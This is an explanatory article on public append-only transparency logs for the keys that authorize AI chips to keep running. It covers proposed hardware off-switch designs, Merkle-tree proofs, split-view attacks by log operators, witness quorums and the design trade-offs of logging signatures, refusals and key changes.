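# Public append-only logs for the keys that authorize AI chips

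## Keys that authorize AI chips, and the idea of logging their use

An authorization key is a secret cryptographic key whose signatures AI chips need to keep running. Requiring these signatures is one of several proposed ways to slow or govern AI through hardware. Training and running the most capable AI systems takes very large numbers of specialized processors. If those processors stop unless designated bodies keep signing new authorizations, the bodies could slow AI development by refusing to sign. They would also have a great deal of power over everyone who owns such chips.

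A public log of the keys' use is a possible check on that power. Every signature, refusal to sign and change of keys would go into a transparency log. Anyone can read such a log, and nobody can alter or remove an old entry without detection. These logs already exist for the certificates that vouch for the identity of websites and for some software releases. None is known to exist for AI chips, so the case for one rests on indirect evidence: mathematical proofs about logs, analysis of designs and threats, the behaviour and failures of existing logs, and experience with other powers whose use was made public.

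### Signatures, hashes and quorums

A digital signature scheme uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a short string of data, called the signature, from a particular message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made with the private key for that exact message. If a single letter of the message changes, the check fails. The public key doesn't help anyone forge signatures, so a chip can carry it openly, and a thief who takes the chip apart won't find a key they can sign with. A valid signature shows that somebody used the private key on the message, but not who did or whether they gave out the signature openly or in secret.

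A hash function turns a file of any size into a fingerprint of fixed length, such as the 256 bits produced by the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and with a good function nobody can in practice find two different files that share one. Signing the fingerprint is therefore in effect signing the whole file. Transparency logs also use hashes to tie every entry to a short signed summary of the log.

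A quorum is the number of key holders who must sign before an action is approved, usually written "k of n". *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) contains pseudocode for the check a chip would run on a proposed software change. The chip computes the SHA-256 hash of the new software and goes through the attached signatures one by one. It skips signatures from signers not on its list or already counted, checks the rest against the signers' public keys, and accepts the change once it has counted k valid signatures.

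With a fixed number of key holders n, raising the quorum k makes wrongful signing harder but wrongful refusal easier. Wrongful signing takes k colluding holders and wrongful refusal takes n − k + 1, so the two numbers always add up to n + 1. Under a 3-of-3 rule, three holders must collude to sign wrongfully, but one can block a signature. Under a 2-of-3 rule, either takes two holders.

### A chip that stops by default

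An unwilling owner can defeat a remote off-switch, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and can block the shutdown command (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*). The proposals therefore work like the dead man's switch in a train cab, in that the chip shuts down when it stops receiving a signal to keep running.

Such a chip needs a public key, a stored allowance of time or work, and a circuit that can cut off something essential. A valid authorization tops up the allowance, and use or the passage of time runs it down. The chip stops when the allowance reaches zero. The authorization can arrive by any route, including a disk carried in by hand, because security depends on the signature, not the connection.

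An authorization also has to be fresh, or an owner could store one and replay it forever. One way to ensure this is to put a date in the message and a secure clock on the chip. Another is to use a nonce, a number that the chip generates for a single use and that the signer must include in the reply. A dated message can work for every chip in the world, while a message with a nonce works only for the chip, or the part of a chip, that generated the nonce.

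The duration of a licence is a compromise. *Technical Options* notes that three-month licences let owners ignore a new rule for up to three months, while licences lasting a few days increase the burden on data centres. A licence could instead expire after a set number of computing cycles, but an owner could then leave chips idle and save the allowance for later.

### Three designs

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described the simplest version in a January post, *d/acc* (2025). He prefers to regulate AI through legal liability, but would turn to the hardware scheme if he became convinced that liability was too weak. The scheme is meant to make it possible to cut the world's available computing power by roughly 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment, to buy time. Industrial AI hardware, but not consumer devices, would contain a trusted chip that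 lets it run only if it receives all three required signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would be identical for all hardware. They therefore couldn't include a nonce from each chip, so a date would presumably have to show that they were current, though Buterin doesn't specify this. He acknowledges that the scheme is a stopgap, because he expects that what runs on a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop about five years later.

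He adds in parentheses that the hardware could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures appeared on a blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers. Each block contains the hash of the previous one, so nobody can change earlier entries unnoticed. A zero-knowledge proof is data that convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Some of these proofs are also short and quick to check, even when the statement concerns a very large body of data. This is probably why he suggests one, since a small security chip could not hold a whole blockchain.

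Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, is more worried about attackers with a laboratory. His design scatters thousands of small circuits called "security blocks" across each chip, and each block controls a simple function the chip needs, such as addition or data routing. When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce and sends it to the authorizer, probably through the chip's owner, and the authorizer signs a licence for that nonce alone. The block checks the licence against a public key built into its wiring and raises its allowance by a set amount. Each operation lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the block halts its part of the chip.

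An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic next to them. Ten thousand blocks of about 40,000 transistors each would use only about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, but Petrie's assumptions imply that a million chips would need trillions of licences over five years. Each licence is for a single chip (strictly, a single circuit), so an authorizer who knows which chips the nonces come from can license one owner's chips and refuse another's. Petrie treats the question of who decides as outside the scope of his paper, but mentions domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement as candidates.

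In Petrie and colleagues' design for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, key holders sign changes to the rules that an AI chip must follow. A tamper-proof enclosure holds the chip and a "guarantee processor", which can read the data and instructions going in and out and enforce rules such as a cap on the computation used to train one model. The key holders could be anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

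*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a later part of the same series, sketches a basic configuration for states. All the approvers, probably major states or blocs, must sign each new ruleset, which expires after a period such as three months. If they cannot agree on the next one, some fraction of them, perhaps a majority, can extend the old one. A chip whose rules have expired locks down or falls back on a restrictive baseline, so a missing signature can stop chips even though the signatures apply to rules. The series also describes operating licences, which an authority could grant or deny to individual devices.

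| | Buterin's soft pause | Petrie's off-switch | FlexHEG rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What key holders sign | One weekly message for all hardware | One licence per circuit, tied to a nonce | New rules, or an extension of the old ones |
| Quorum | 3 of 3 | Open; Petrie suggests a quorum against key theft | All approvers for new rules, fewer for an extension |
| Effect of silence | All covered hardware stops within about a week | The chips without licences stop | Chips lock down or fall back on a baseline when the rules expire |
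| Can signers single out one owner? | No, provided the signatures are public | Yes | Indirectly, by rules aimed at one type of chip; directly if operating licences exist |

### From all-or-nothing to an audit of the signers

The logging idea begins with the proviso in the table. Buterin does not explain why publication would help, but the likely reasoning is that a signature valid for every chip still helps only the owners who have a copy of it. Suppose three bodies announce a pause but want to exempt a military data centre. They could sign as usual, give the signatures only to that data centre, and tell everyone else that they had refused. If the hardware runs only on proof of publication, this trick fails, because anyone can copy the signatures that the data centre uses.

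This is also the only purpose Buterin gives for publication. He wants authorization to be "all-or-nothing", unlike shutdowns by legal order, which he expects to end up with exemptions for militaries and others. He does not propose the blockchain as a way to audit the three bodies. His scheme assigns nobody to read the record, which would hold only signatures and would not show refusals or changes of keys. Still, his remark could easily be extended into a proposal to log the keys' use, because once working authorizations have to be public, outsiders can begin to check the people who issue them.

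The other designs include related ideas. Petrie suggests, as future work, that his security blocks could produce a tamper-resistant audit log, but its entries would describe the computations that chips had performed, so it would help monitor chip owners rather than signers. Petrie and colleagues come closer to logging the use of keys when they write that authorities should ideally be able to prove which licences they have or have not issued. For example, a state might want to assure other states that it has issued no operating licence for a given device, so that everyone can treat the device as inoperable even if no inspector can reach it.

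Proving this is difficult. Showing a signature proves that a key holder signed something, but proving that they did not sign something would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the private key, according to *Technical Options*. A log would make the problem smaller, at least in principle, but only if chips reject any authorization that is not in it. Searching the log would then show whether a *working* authorization exists, whatever else the key holder may have signed in private.

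### Why the key holders need watching, and what to log

Some of the clearest reasons to distrust key holders come from the proposals themselves. *International Security Applications* describes a state that has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips. That state could refuse to sign any further update and keep its chips running while everyone else's lock down. The paper also describes the opposite abuse, in which all approvers agree on stricter rules, but one of them, or a small group, secretly signs an extension of the old rules for its own data centres. The chips running on that extension could not detect that a newer ruleset exists. A key can also do harm when its holder is honest. Petrie notes that a thief with the private key could produce unlimited valid licences, and that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the key would permanently disable the chips.

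The usual countermeasures, which restrict what a key holder can do, are quorums, secure hardware for storing keys, and signing devices that number each signature so that two conflicting ones cannot both pass. A log would let other people find out what a holder has done, but would not prevent it. To do this, the log needs entries for three kinds of event.

Signatures are easy to log because each one is already a piece of data. A withheld signature is an authorization that was due or requested but that a key holder did not give. It produces no data, so somebody has to record the deadline or request and the lack of an answer. Key changes matter because they determine whose signatures will count from then on. A flexHEG update can change the list of approvers and the number of votes required, so whoever gets one such update through may control all the later ones. In Petrie's design, the public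 key is part of the chip's permanent wiring, which makes it very hard to secretly swap the key on existing chips but also hard to retire a stolen key. He recommends separate keys for separate batches of chips to limit the damage from a theft.

A log of these events involves four roles besides the key holders:

- The log operator runs the log, adds the entries and signs a summary of all of them, the tree head, at regular moments.
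- A witness is an independent party that countersigns a tree head only after checking that it extends the last one the witness saw.
- A monitor reads the entries and looks for ones that should not be there, or for ones that are missing.
- The verifying chip is the AI chip itself, or the guarantee processor beside it, which checks before it goes on running that an authorization is both validly signed and in the log.

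### Where matters stand in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no government, treaty or chip maker is known to have adopted authorization keys for AI chips, and there is no known public log of their use. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty hardware mechanisms for feasibility. Ansari judged on-chip metering, the class in which he or she puts both Petrie's security blocks and flexHEGs, to be technically plausible but without working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years for development, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Ansari describes the treaty proposals as still conceptual or in early negotiation.

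US lawmakers have so far concentrated on where chips are. The Chip Security Act would require chip makers to track the location of advanced processors and to notify the government of suspected diversion. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that in early December the last congressional leader whose consent was necessary agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The act would not give anyone the power to switch a chip off. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who co-sponsors it, has announced a plan for something much closer to an authorization key. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), he plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to have an operating licence and to verify it before connecting. It is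 not yet clear who would sign these licences.

The public debate over AI "kill switches" in September 2026 is mostly about the power to shut down AI systems, not the keys that authorize chips. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) describes a stalled federal bill that would require AI companies to build shutdown mechanisms and let the Department of Homeland Security use them, and a California panel that will study the idea. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch that September. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have left unclear who would use such a switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Those questions also apply to the holders of authorization keys.

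A rival approach tries to do without continuing signatures. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a ten-year halt to the training of new frontier models. Chip makers would support the halt by producing only "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones. These chips need no weekly permission, because the limit is in what they can compute. But Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers, told Nautilus in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that such chips could also be set up to run only approved models. That variant would again need someone to approve the models.

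## What the cryptography of an append-only log proves

The operator of a log of authorizations may be a key holder or be friendly with one, so the log is a useful check only if outsiders can detect when the operator rewrites it. Transparency logs make this possible with a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that Ralph Merkle proposed in 1979. The single short hash at the top depends on every entry below it, so a reader who keeps that hash can later tell whether anyone has changed those entries.

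### Building the tree

Take a log of eight weekly authorizations, numbered 0 to 7 and written e0 to e7. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give exact rules for the tree. They wrote the rules for website certificates but note that the mechanism works for any binary data. Let H be a hash function such as SHA-256, and let ‖ mean joining two strings end to end. The operator puts a zero byte in front of each entry and hashes it, which gives a leaf hash:

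Li = H(0x00 ‖ ei)

The operator then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, puts a one byte in front, and hashes again:

node = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

The eight leaves are combined in pairs to form four nodes, then two, then the root, R8. In the diagram, N45 is the node over entries 4 and 5, and N03 is the node over entries 0 to 3.

```
                   R8
            /              \
         N03                N47
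        /    \             /    \
     N01      N23       N45      N67
     / \      / \       / \      / \
   L0   L1  L2   L3   L4   L5  L6   L7
```

The zero and one bytes distinguish leaves from nodes. Without them, somebody could present the string L4 ‖ L5 as an entry, because its hash would be N45, which is in the tree.

The number of entries does not have to be a power of two. The left branch holds the largest power of two smaller than the total, and the right branch holds the rest. A log with six entries therefore has four on the left and two on the right, and its root is R6 = H(0x01 ‖ N03 ‖ N45). Both of those nodes also appear in the tree of eight, because the hash of a full branch never changes as the log grows.

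The operator signs the tree head, which consists of the root, the number of entries and the time. With SHA-256, the root is 32 bytes long, however many authorizations it covers.

Suppose the operator secretly alters entry 2. This changes L2, and therefore N23, N03 and R8. Every tree with at least three entries contains entry 2, so every tree head from the third onwards changes, including those not yet issued. The operator can recalculate the whole tree in a fraction of a second and sign new heads for it. Readers can detect the alteration only if someone kept an old tree head that no longer matches the new tree.

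### Two short proofs

Suppose the owner of a chip has authorization 4 and wants to convince the chip that it is in the log. The chip already has a signed tree head for eight entries. The owner could send the whole log, but an inclusion proof of three hashes is enough: L5, N67 and N03. The chip calculates:

L4 = H(0x00 ‖ e4)
N45 = H(0x01 ‖ L4 ‖ L5)
N47 = H(0x01 ‖ N45 ‖ N67)
R8 = H(0x01 ‖ N03 ‖ N47)

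The verifier then compares the result with the root in the tree head. The entry's position in the log determines whether each supplied hash goes on the left or the right. Changing one letter of the authorization would change L4 and everything above it. To get a false authorization accepted, a forger would have to find other hashes that still lead to R8, which would require two different inputs with the same hash.

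An inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and a log has to double in size to gain a level. Zhang's *Right to History* (2026) applied the same kind of tree to records of what AI agents do on a user's computer. It measured inclusion proofs of 448 bytes for a log of 10,000 entries, which is 14 hashes of 32 bytes each. A log that gained one authorization a week would have about 520 entries after ten years, and its proofs would need at most ten hashes. Even for a log of four trillion of Petrie's per-circuit licences, a proof would need only 42 hashes, or 1,344 bytes, although storing the licences would be a much larger problem.

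Older tamper-evident logs used a chain in which each hash covers one new entry and the previous hash. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) compared this chain with a hash tree for a log of 80 million events. A proof that a randomly chosen event was in the chain could be about 800 megabytes, because the reader has to follow the chain through every event between that one and the latest hash. With the tree, the proof was about 3 kilobytes.

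A consistency proof compares two tree heads. Suppose a reader kept the head from when the log had six entries and now receives one for eight. The operator supplies N03, N45 and N67. The reader calculates R6 = H(0x01 ‖ N03 ‖ N45) and checks it against the old head. The reader then calculates N47 = H(0x01 ‖ N45 ‖ N67) and R8 = H(0x01 ‖ N03 ‖ N47), and checks R8 against the new head. Both calculations use N03 and N45, so if both checks pass, the reader can confirm without seeing any entries that the first six are the same in both trees.

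An operator who had altered entry 2 would fail this test. The old root depends on the original N03 and the new root on the altered one, but the proof contains only one value for N03, which must reproduce both roots.

Neither proof quickly shows whether an entry is missing. In a log ordered by time, a monitor checking that no authorization exists for a certain week has to download the entries, recalculate the root to confirm that the list is complete, and search through them. Crosby and Wallach describe a way to shorten the search. An entry can carry a mark, which every node above it then carries too, and the hashes include these marks. A reader who asks for all marked entries can skip any branch without a mark and still be certain of having the full list. In a log of authorizations, the operator could use this to prove that a list of key changes is complete, provided the submitters marked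 the changes correctly.

### What researchers have proved, and under which assumptions

These proofs assume that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash or forge a signature without the private key. Nobody has proved either assumption for the functions in everyday use, but cryptographers rely on both because many years of attempts to break those functions have failed.

Crosby and Wallach did not trust the log's operator at all. They required historical consistency, which means that if a valid consistency proof connects two tree heads, valid inclusion proofs for any position that exists under the older head must show the same entry under both. Their system also requires those who submit entries to immediately pass the tree heads they receive to auditors, at least one of whom must be honest. Every tree head must have some chance of being audited. If the operator knows that nobody will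 check a particular head, the operator can tamper with the entries it covers, and the log is no longer tamper-evident by their definition.

Dowling, Günther and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency*, proved four properties of the system that logs website certificates. Their definitions treat entries as arbitrary strings of data, so the results should carry over to a log of authorizations built in the same way:

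- An operator cannot produce two different lists of entries that match the same tree head.
- An operator cannot produce a valid inclusion proof for an entry that is absent from the list under that tree head.
- An operator cannot produce a valid consistency proof between two tree heads unless the older list is the beginning of the newer one.
- A dishonest monitor cannot frame an honest operator for leaving out an entry that the operator promised to add.

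All four depend on the hash function, and the protection against framing also depends on unforgeable signatures.

The security argument shows that any successful attack on the log would also break the hash function. Suppose an attacker has two different lists of eight entries with the same root, and we compare the two trees from the top down. If the inputs to the top hash differ, the attacker has found two different inputs with the same hash, which breaks the hash function. If the inputs match, the hashes one level down also match, and we compare their inputs in the same way. Because the lists differ somewhere, we must eventually find different inputs with the same hash. Consistency proofs require a longer argument with more cases, but the conclusion is the same.

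Dowling and colleagues prove a stronger result than Crosby, whose earlier proofs assumed that an operator had calculated each root from a real list of entries. They allow for a dishonest operator, who can sign any 256 bits as a root. Their theorems show that such an operator cannot fool monitors and auditors who eventually share all the tree heads they have seen. The theorems assume that this sharing will happen, and they leave out threats in which somebody fails to act.

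*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) used Tamarin, a program for checking security protocols, to check whether Certificate Transparency always identifies those responsible when a browser accepts a false certificate, without blaming anyone innocent. The analysis assumed perfect cryptography. It found that this holds if both the monitor and the log are honest. When only the monitor is honest, Tamarin found a counterexample in which a corrupt certificate authority issues a false certificate and a corrupt log hides it from the monitor.

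The attack works partly because browsers accept a promise in place of an inclusion proof. When somebody submits a certificate, the log's operator usually returns a signed promise to add it within 24 hours. A dishonest operator can sign the promise and never add the certificate, and Dowling and colleagues acknowledge that no cryptography can prevent this. The broken promise is evidence of misconduct, but only if somebody who has it checks it against a later tree head. Treitz found that none of the browsers examined checks inclusion itself, for privacy and efficiency reasons. Chrome instead lets users volunteer to send a random selection of promises to a monitor run by Google. According to Treitz's analysis, this removes the need to assume an honest log.

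A log of AI chip authorizations could avoid promises to add entries later. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) explains that Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, already runs logs that respond to a submission only once it is in the tree. In *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the web, the certificate authority first enters the information in its log. The certificate then consists of that information, an inclusion proof and signatures on the tree. An authorization in this format could not work until it was in some version of the log, though not necessarily the version everyone else sees.

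### Two valid histories

A dishonest operator can deceive readers without rewriting anything, by keeping two logs under the same name and showing each to different people. This is called a split view.

In the earlier example of a pause that secretly exempts a military data centre, entry 7 could record in the public version of the log that the key holders refused to sign, and in the data centre's version it could be a working authorization. The two trees share their first seven entries, and therefore N03, N45 and L6, and differ only in L7 and the nodes above it. The operator signs both roots. A chip in the data centre gets a valid inclusion proof for its authorization, consisting of L6, N45 and N03. If it has kept the tree head from when the log had six entries, it also gets a valid consistency proof. A member of the public who checks the refusal gets equally valid proofs. Because each version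 is internally correct, neither the chip nor the member of the public can find anything wrong with the one they have.

Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They write that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party, because an operator can evade their auditing methods by showing inconsistent versions to different clients. Needing that trust is a poor basis for a log meant to reduce the need to trust powerful institutions.

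Once the operator's two versions of the log diverge, no consistency proof can ever connect them. If the data centre's chips store the last tree head they accepted, the operator has to keep supplying them with the secret version for as long as they run, and a single tree head that reaches someone following the other version can expose the fraud. Keeping the versions separate would be risky on the ordinary internet, but it is much easier if the chips are in a closed facility where the authorizations arrive on a disk.

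### Comparing tree heads

The simplest remedy is gossip, in which readers show each other the tree heads they have received. Two signed heads with the same number of entries but different roots prove that the operator cheated, and anyone with the operator's public key can check them. *Fortress* (2026), a proposal for logs that use connections between users to resist split views, proves that framing its server when it is honest is no easier than forging the server's signature. If the two heads cover different numbers of entries, a reader has to ask for a consistency proof, and an operator who cannot supply one may blame a technical fault for a while.

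Dowling and colleagues describe several ways for browsers to gossip. Browsers could leave tree heads with the websites they visit, for other visitors to collect, or send what they have seen to a trusted auditor. Sending it to an auditor reveals which websites people use. Device-independent authorizations would mostly avoid this privacy problem, because every chip receives the same ones. Per-chip licences would not, because they could reveal who owns which chips and how heavily they use them.

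Gossip only works between readers who are in contact, and in the example the data centre wants the deception to succeed. By the time gossip detects a split view, the chips have also already run. Treitz concludes that, unlike Chrome's audits, gossip does not remove the need for an honest log in the certificate system. Gossip cannot detect a promised entry that the operator leaves out of every version, because all readers then have identical tree heads.

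### Witnesses

Witnesses can compare tree heads before anyone relies on a new one, because each witness requires a consistency proof from the last head it signed before it countersigns the next. The chip carries a list of n witnesses and rejects any tree head without valid countersignatures from at least k of them. It can do this offline, so an operator can't avoid the check by cutting a data centre off from outside networks. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026), which applies the idea to hardware benchmarks, notes that a Merkle root alone does not prevent a split view, but a required countersignature does unless the witnesses collude. Some software logs already use networks of witnesses.

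An operator needs at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses to create a split view, where n is the number of witnesses and k is the number of countersignatures on each tree head. A split view needs two conflicting tree heads, which together carry 2k countersignatures. Since there are only n witnesses, at least 2k − n of them must have signed both heads. An honest witness never does this, because neither head extends the other.

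With 15 witnesses and a quorum of ten, a split view needs at least five dishonest witnesses. Those five sign both tree heads, and the operator shows one version to five of the honest witnesses and the other version to the remaining five. Each honest witness signs the only version it has seen, so each head collects ten signatures. If only four witnesses were dishonest, each head would need six honest signatures, or twelve in all, and there are only eleven honest witnesses.

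The same quorum also fails if too many witnesses are offline. If six of the 15 are offline, only nine remain, and the log cannot issue a tree head that chips will accept. As with a quorum of key holders, it takes n − k + 1 absences to stop the log.

| Quorum out of 15 | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Absent witnesses that stop the log |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 9 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 9 | 3 | 7 |
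| 10 | 5 | 6 |
| 11 | 7 | 5 |
| 12 | 9 | 4 |
| 15 | 15 | 1 |

A quorum of less than half the witnesses gives no protection against split views, because two separate groups of honest witnesses could sign the two versions. Above half, each increase of one in the quorum means that an attacker must corrupt two more witnesses, but also that it takes one fewer absent witness to stop the log. Engineers call these two goals safety (nobody accepts a false state) and availability (the system keeps working). With a fixed number of witnesses, increasing one reduces the other. If chips stop by default, an unavailable log could stop them too.

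Adding witnesses helps with both goals. Suppose the log must withstand f bad witnesses, who may sign everything or nothing. Preventing a split view requires 2k − n to be greater than f, and keeping the log running without the bad witnesses requires k to be at most n − f. Together these conditions require n to be greater than 3f. Fifteen witnesses can therefore withstand four bad ones, but withstanding five would take 16 witnesses and a quorum of 11. Special hardware can raise this limit. Zhang cites work by Chun and colleagues in which a trusted component that can only add to its record raised the share of faulty machines a system could withstand from a third to a half. Witnesses should benefit similarly if their signing devices refuse to countersign two conflicting heads.

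The arithmetic treats witnesses as independent, but fifteen witnesses whose keys are all held by the same two cloud companies may amount to only two. A witness that restores its records from an old backup can also sign a conflicting head by accident, because it no longer has a record of the newer one. Countersignatures also take up space, especially if they must withstand future quantum computers. Benjamin and colleagues give 64 bytes as the size of a compact signature today and 2,420 bytes for ML-DSA-44, one of the standard replacements. Ten countersignatures would grow from 640 bytes to about 24 kilobytes, which is manageable for a weekly message but a burden if thousands of circuits on every chip each have to check them.

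### Anchoring in a blockchain

Another remedy is to publish each tree head where everyone can see it and nobody can show different people different versions. Crosby and Wallach suggest a newspaper, and the blockchain in Buterin's proposal serves the same purpose. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) states as a theorem that an attacker cannot give two users different valid views if the log stays synchronized with a publicly visible record that holds only one current root. Its design also lets users post requests on the public record, where any request the operator ignores remains as evidence. This could help document withheld signatures.

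The theorem assumes that users see the same public record. A person with an internet connection can consult several copies, but a chip in a closed data centre must distinguish the real blockchain from an imitation using only the data its owner supplies. A zero-knowledge proof would keep the check short, but the chip would still need a rule for recognizing the real chain. On Ethereum, for example, a block becomes final when validators holding two-thirds of the staked currency have voted for it, which is in effect a very large witness quorum with the same threshold as ten out of 15. Anchoring therefore replaces a short list of named witnesses with a larger group whose membership changes more, and makes the chips depend on a system their designers do not control.

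### What remains outside the proofs

These methods protect only entries that somebody has submitted. If the key holders sign an authorization and hand it over privately, no hash in the tree changes, and every proof remains valid. Dowling and colleagues make the same point about certificates, writing that no theoretical measure can force an authority to log a certificate or a browser to reject an unlogged one. If chips reject unlogged authorizations, the key holders have a strong reason to log them, but this gives them no reason to log refusals, because a chip never needs to see a refusal.

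The proofs do not show that an entry is true. If a key holder records that a request arrived on Friday when it arrived on Monday, or that it was refused for safety reasons when the motive was commercial, the false entry gets a valid inclusion proof just as a true one would. Witnesses would not notice, because they check only that the new tree extends the old one and do not need to read the entries.

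Someone still has to read the log's entries, and that may not happen. Treitz's model includes dishonest monitors who find a false certificate and keep quiet. It also assumes that honest monitors know which certificates are genuine because the website's owner, who ordered those certificates, has told them. Outsiders reading a log of AI chip authorizations could check the signatures, dates and quorum against published rules, but they would have no comparable list of the authorizations that the key holders should have signed.

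## Design analysis: recording signatures, refusals and key changes

Nobody has published a design for publicly logging the signatures, refusals and key changes of AI chip authorizers. Many of the parts exist, some in the chip proposals and others in systems built for different kinds of keys. Combining them shows which events a log could reliably record and who would gain new power over the chips.

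### Asking for entries or requiring them

In the simplest arrangement, the key holders promise to log every authorization they sign, and the chips check only the signatures. The chips therefore accept an authorization that was never logged. If someone finds such an authorization, its absence from the log is evidence of misuse, but the only copy may be inside the data centre that benefits from it.

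A stricter design builds the rule into the device that holds the private key. *Keys in the Clouds* (2018) describes a service that keeps people's keys in a protected part of a server's processor. Before each use of a key, the service writes a log entry with the time, the key, the type of operation, the input and the output. In *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)*, Cheval, Moreira and Ryan (2023) analysed a related system called transparent decryption, in which several trustees each hold a share of a decryption key. Anyone who wants a message decrypted must first enter the request in a public log. A trustee's device acts only after checking an inclusion proof for the request and a consistency proof from the last tree head it saw. Using ProVerif, a program for checking security protocols, they proved that if a secret leaks, an owner who can read and verify the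 log will find a request to decrypt it. The proof assumes the trustees' devices follow the rules.

Authorization keys could be kept in similar devices, although none of the chip proposals makes signing depend on a log entry. The weak point would be any copy of the key held elsewhere. Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places in case the key is lost. Someone could use any of these backups to sign without a log entry, unless the backup works only inside another device that enforces the same rule.

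The strictest arrangement puts the rule in the AI chip, which runs only on logged authorizations. To renew its allowance, the chip would take four steps:

1. Check that enough key holders signed the authorization and that it covers the current period.
2. Use the inclusion proof to calculate the root of the log's tree.
3. Check that the operator and at least k witnesses signed a recent tree head with that root.
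4. Add the new allowance.

Nobody has proposed the full four-step check for AI chips. The closest published proposal is an option in *d/acc* to require proof that the signatures appeared on a blockchain. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) proposed witness countersignatures for other authorities, such as those that sign website certificates and software updates. To get a false statement accepted, someone who steals the authority's key must then either corrupt enough witnesses or show the statement to honest ones. In principle, the four-step check adds little to designs whose chips already verify signatures offline.

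A key holder or a thief can still sign an authorization in secret, but a chip that performs this check correctly will not run on it until it is public. The check also works in a closed facility. For authorizations that are the same for all chips, data only has to travel inwards, so it could pass through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. In *Technical Options*, Petrie and Aarne suggest using data diodes to deliver licences.

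The check is harder to fit into Petrie's scattered security blocks. With a quorum of ten witnesses, each block would verify 12 signatures instead of one and compute a few dozen hashes. It would also have to store a 32-byte public key for each witness, or 480 bytes for 15 witnesses. Syta and colleagues' method would save space by merging all the countersignatures into one signature of less than 100 bytes that is nearly as quick to check as an ordinary one.

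Alternatively, one controller on each chip could check the log while the blocks check only their licences. Ansari notes that the single guarantee processor in a flexHEG is easier to harden than many scattered circuits but is a single point of failure. This controller would have the same weakness. An outside thief would gain little by breaking it, since the blocks would still require valid licences, but a state that helps sign licences and owns chips could then run them without a record in the log.

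### The log as a further veto

If chips reject unlogged authorizations, anyone who can stop the log can stop the chips. Any one of the three signing bodies in Buterin's scheme can already stop the chips. Adding a log with one operator and 15 witnesses, ten of whom must countersign, would give the same power to the operator alone and to any six witnesses acting together, though neither the operator nor the witnesses would have a mandate to decide whether AI development should continue.

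Small groups of witnesses make this worse. Niels (2023), writing on the mailing list of the transparency-log project Sigsum, worked out the smallest safe quorum for groups of up to ten. In a group of one, two or three, every member must sign, so each has a veto. Four is the smallest group that can lose a member without stopping the log.

Witnesses could also start to judge what they countersign. Syta and colleagues encourage them to check statements against known policies and to withhold countersignatures from those that fail. This is sensible for website certificates, but for AI chips it would turn witnesses into additional approvers. Syta and colleagues also describe two kinds of countersignature, one stating that the witness has seen a statement and the other that the witness has validated it. Chips could require only the first. A witness who objected to an authorization could then withhold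 the second and make the objection public without blocking the authorization.

A grace period would reduce the damage from an outage. The key holders could log each authorization early, so that the operator has time for repairs before chips need the authorization. Petrie similarly recommends licences that last for days, so that owners have time to restore a broken connection or carry the licences in by hand. However, logging early would slow a pause. If weekly authorizations enter the log a week ahead, the last chips stop about two weeks after the last signature instead of one. The extra week hardly matters for the pause of one to two years that Buterin has in mind, but it could matter a great deal in an emergency that unfolds over days.

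Chips could instead accept an unlogged authorization for a short time and require the inclusion proof later. A chip can't distinguish a log outage from an owner withholding the proof, so it would have to record that the proof was missing and reject further authorizations until the owner supplied it. This would limit a secret authorization to one grace period. Petrie's main design gives the blocks no memory that survives a restart, so an owner could erase this record by restarting the chip. He also describes a variant with antifuses, tiny links that a circuit can permanently alter once, and estimates that 2,000 of them could count daily licences for five years. A similar counter could record grace periods.

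Outages would also do less harm if chips slowed down instead of stopping. Aarne and Petrie, in *International Security Applications*, argue that expired rules would be less catastrophic if chips fell back on a baseline that still allowed most uses other than AI research and development, but they expect this to be very difficult to build in early versions. In any case, chips should need the log only when they renew their allowance. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a model for governing AI agents through licences, makes the same separation. A slow online process signs licences, the hardware meters usage offline, and nothing a running model does may depend on reaching the signing process.

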